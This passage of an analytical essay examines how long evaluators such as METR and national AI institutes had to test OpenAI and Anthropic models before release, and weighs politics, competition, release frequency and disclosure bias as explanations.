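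METR's evaluation of GPT-4.5 was its shortest of any OpenAI model in the series. OpenAI did not regard GPT-4.5 as a frontier model, which explains the short test more simply than politics does, although this launch is the closest match between politics and testing times in the record. The model came out 16 days after the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration and Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. METR's testing time then doubled at the next launch.

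On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and dropped "safety" from its name. METR began its longest evaluation five weeks later.

METR is a private non-profit, so its testing periods may be a poor guide to how much time the government's own testers had. A change of policy would affect government testers most directly, but their testing periods are the least well documented. After it was renamed, CAISI had a week with each of two Claude models. Before that, it had a "limited period" with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with o1, which could have been more or less than a week.

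### Competition, DeepSeek and smaller releases

Competition is the best-documented reason for any one short testing period. OpenAI's leaders chose GPT-4o's May 2024 launch date largely because Google's conference was the next day. Competition can therefore explain why testing was already rushed before Trump took office in 2025.

Competitive pressure continued. ewanpanter (2026), in *Working Notes*, observed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 within 45 minutes of Claude Opus 4.6, which UK AISI had access to for three working days. This suggests that the companies watch each other's launch dates closely, although it doesn't prove that either cut its testing to match. GPT-5 came out in an equally competitive market, after METR had three weeks of access.

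The Chinese company DeepSeek became a new competitor when it released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Longterm Wiki estimates that R1 nearly matched the leading closed models at a twenty-seventh of the cost, and that open models narrowed their lag behind closed ones from 16 months to between three and six months during 2025. Sam Altman responded within days of R1's success by writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's model affected OpenAI's schedule.

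DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so comparing testing times before and after that date can't separate the effects of the two events. Either one would also be expected to keep testing windows short through the spring, but METR's evaluation of o3 lasted about twice as long as its week with GPT-4.5.

More frequent releases are a less dramatic cause of shorter testing, but probably a more lasting one. Fourteen months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with one updated version in between. OpenAI launched Codex-Max 104 days after GPT-5, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5.

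If three developers each released a model every ten weeks, and one evaluation team gave every model the four weeks in the European code's example, the team would have to fit twelve weeks of testing into every ten. It would have to hire more people, skip some models or spend less time on each, even if the developers offered as much access as it wanted.

Models that are a smaller step up from their predecessors may also need less testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, lists planned increases in a model's size and the ease of reversing a release among the factors that affect how long assessment needs to take. Codex-Max may be an example. METR judged it an incremental improvement, meaning that the step was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5 and involved no important changes in the model's design or in what it could access. Its evaluation took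 two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5, but METR gave no reason for the difference.

Smaller steps between models would explain a short test of Codex-Max much better than a short test of Opus 4.6, for which Apollo thought it would need new experiments. Several small steps can also add up to a large one. METR lists no report on an OpenAI model between Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. Over that period, its best estimate of the length of task that OpenAI's newest model could complete half the time rose from under three hours to about 11 hours. METR had little confidence in the second figure and had updated its set of tasks, but few people would call a fourfold increase incremental. Short tests of small updates are safe only if someone regularly measures how much the models have changed in total since the last one that had a long test.

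### The windows nobody published

METR's list of evaluations contains 15 reports up to September 2026. The developers were not involved in three of them, all on Chinese models, so those have no testing window before release. Of the other 12, only six have a window of known length. This is the best series in the record, but the six models with missing lengths include GPT-4, its natural starting point; o1, the last launch before January 2025; and GPT-5.6 Sol, its most recent OpenAI model.

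The gaps are larger for other companies. Nine of the 15 launches in the combined table are OpenAI's, five are Anthropic's and one is Google's. Meta and xAI don't appear. An industry trend drawn from this record would mostly reflect OpenAI's launches, and it would leave out launches that had no safety report, where testing may have been shortest.

Leaks also bias the evidence toward short testing windows. The figures for OpenAI's own GPT-4o tests and for o3's shortest window became public because employees or testers were unhappy enough to talk to reporters, and people who have plenty of time rarely do that. Suppose that testing windows at 20 launches ranged from one week to four, with no trend, and that insiders complained only about the five shortest. If three of those five happened to fall in one year, the press would report a collapse in testing time that had not happened.

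Voluntary disclosure can have the opposite bias. A developer has more reason to publish the testing time if it gave an evaluator three weeks than if it gave three days. METR published a detailed timeline for Codex-Max and praised OpenAI's openness over GPT-5, but OpenAI had the right to review both reports. The bias is not absolute, since OpenAI and Anthropic published some embarrassing figures, such as Apollo's three days with Astra.

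A few more numbers would narrow the possibilities considerably. The length of ARC's access to GPT-4 would show how large the early fall was, and the length of METR's access to o1 could revive or end the case for a drop in 2025. The American and British institutes know how many days they had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the autumn of 2024, and could say whether a week with a Claude model a year later was a reduction.
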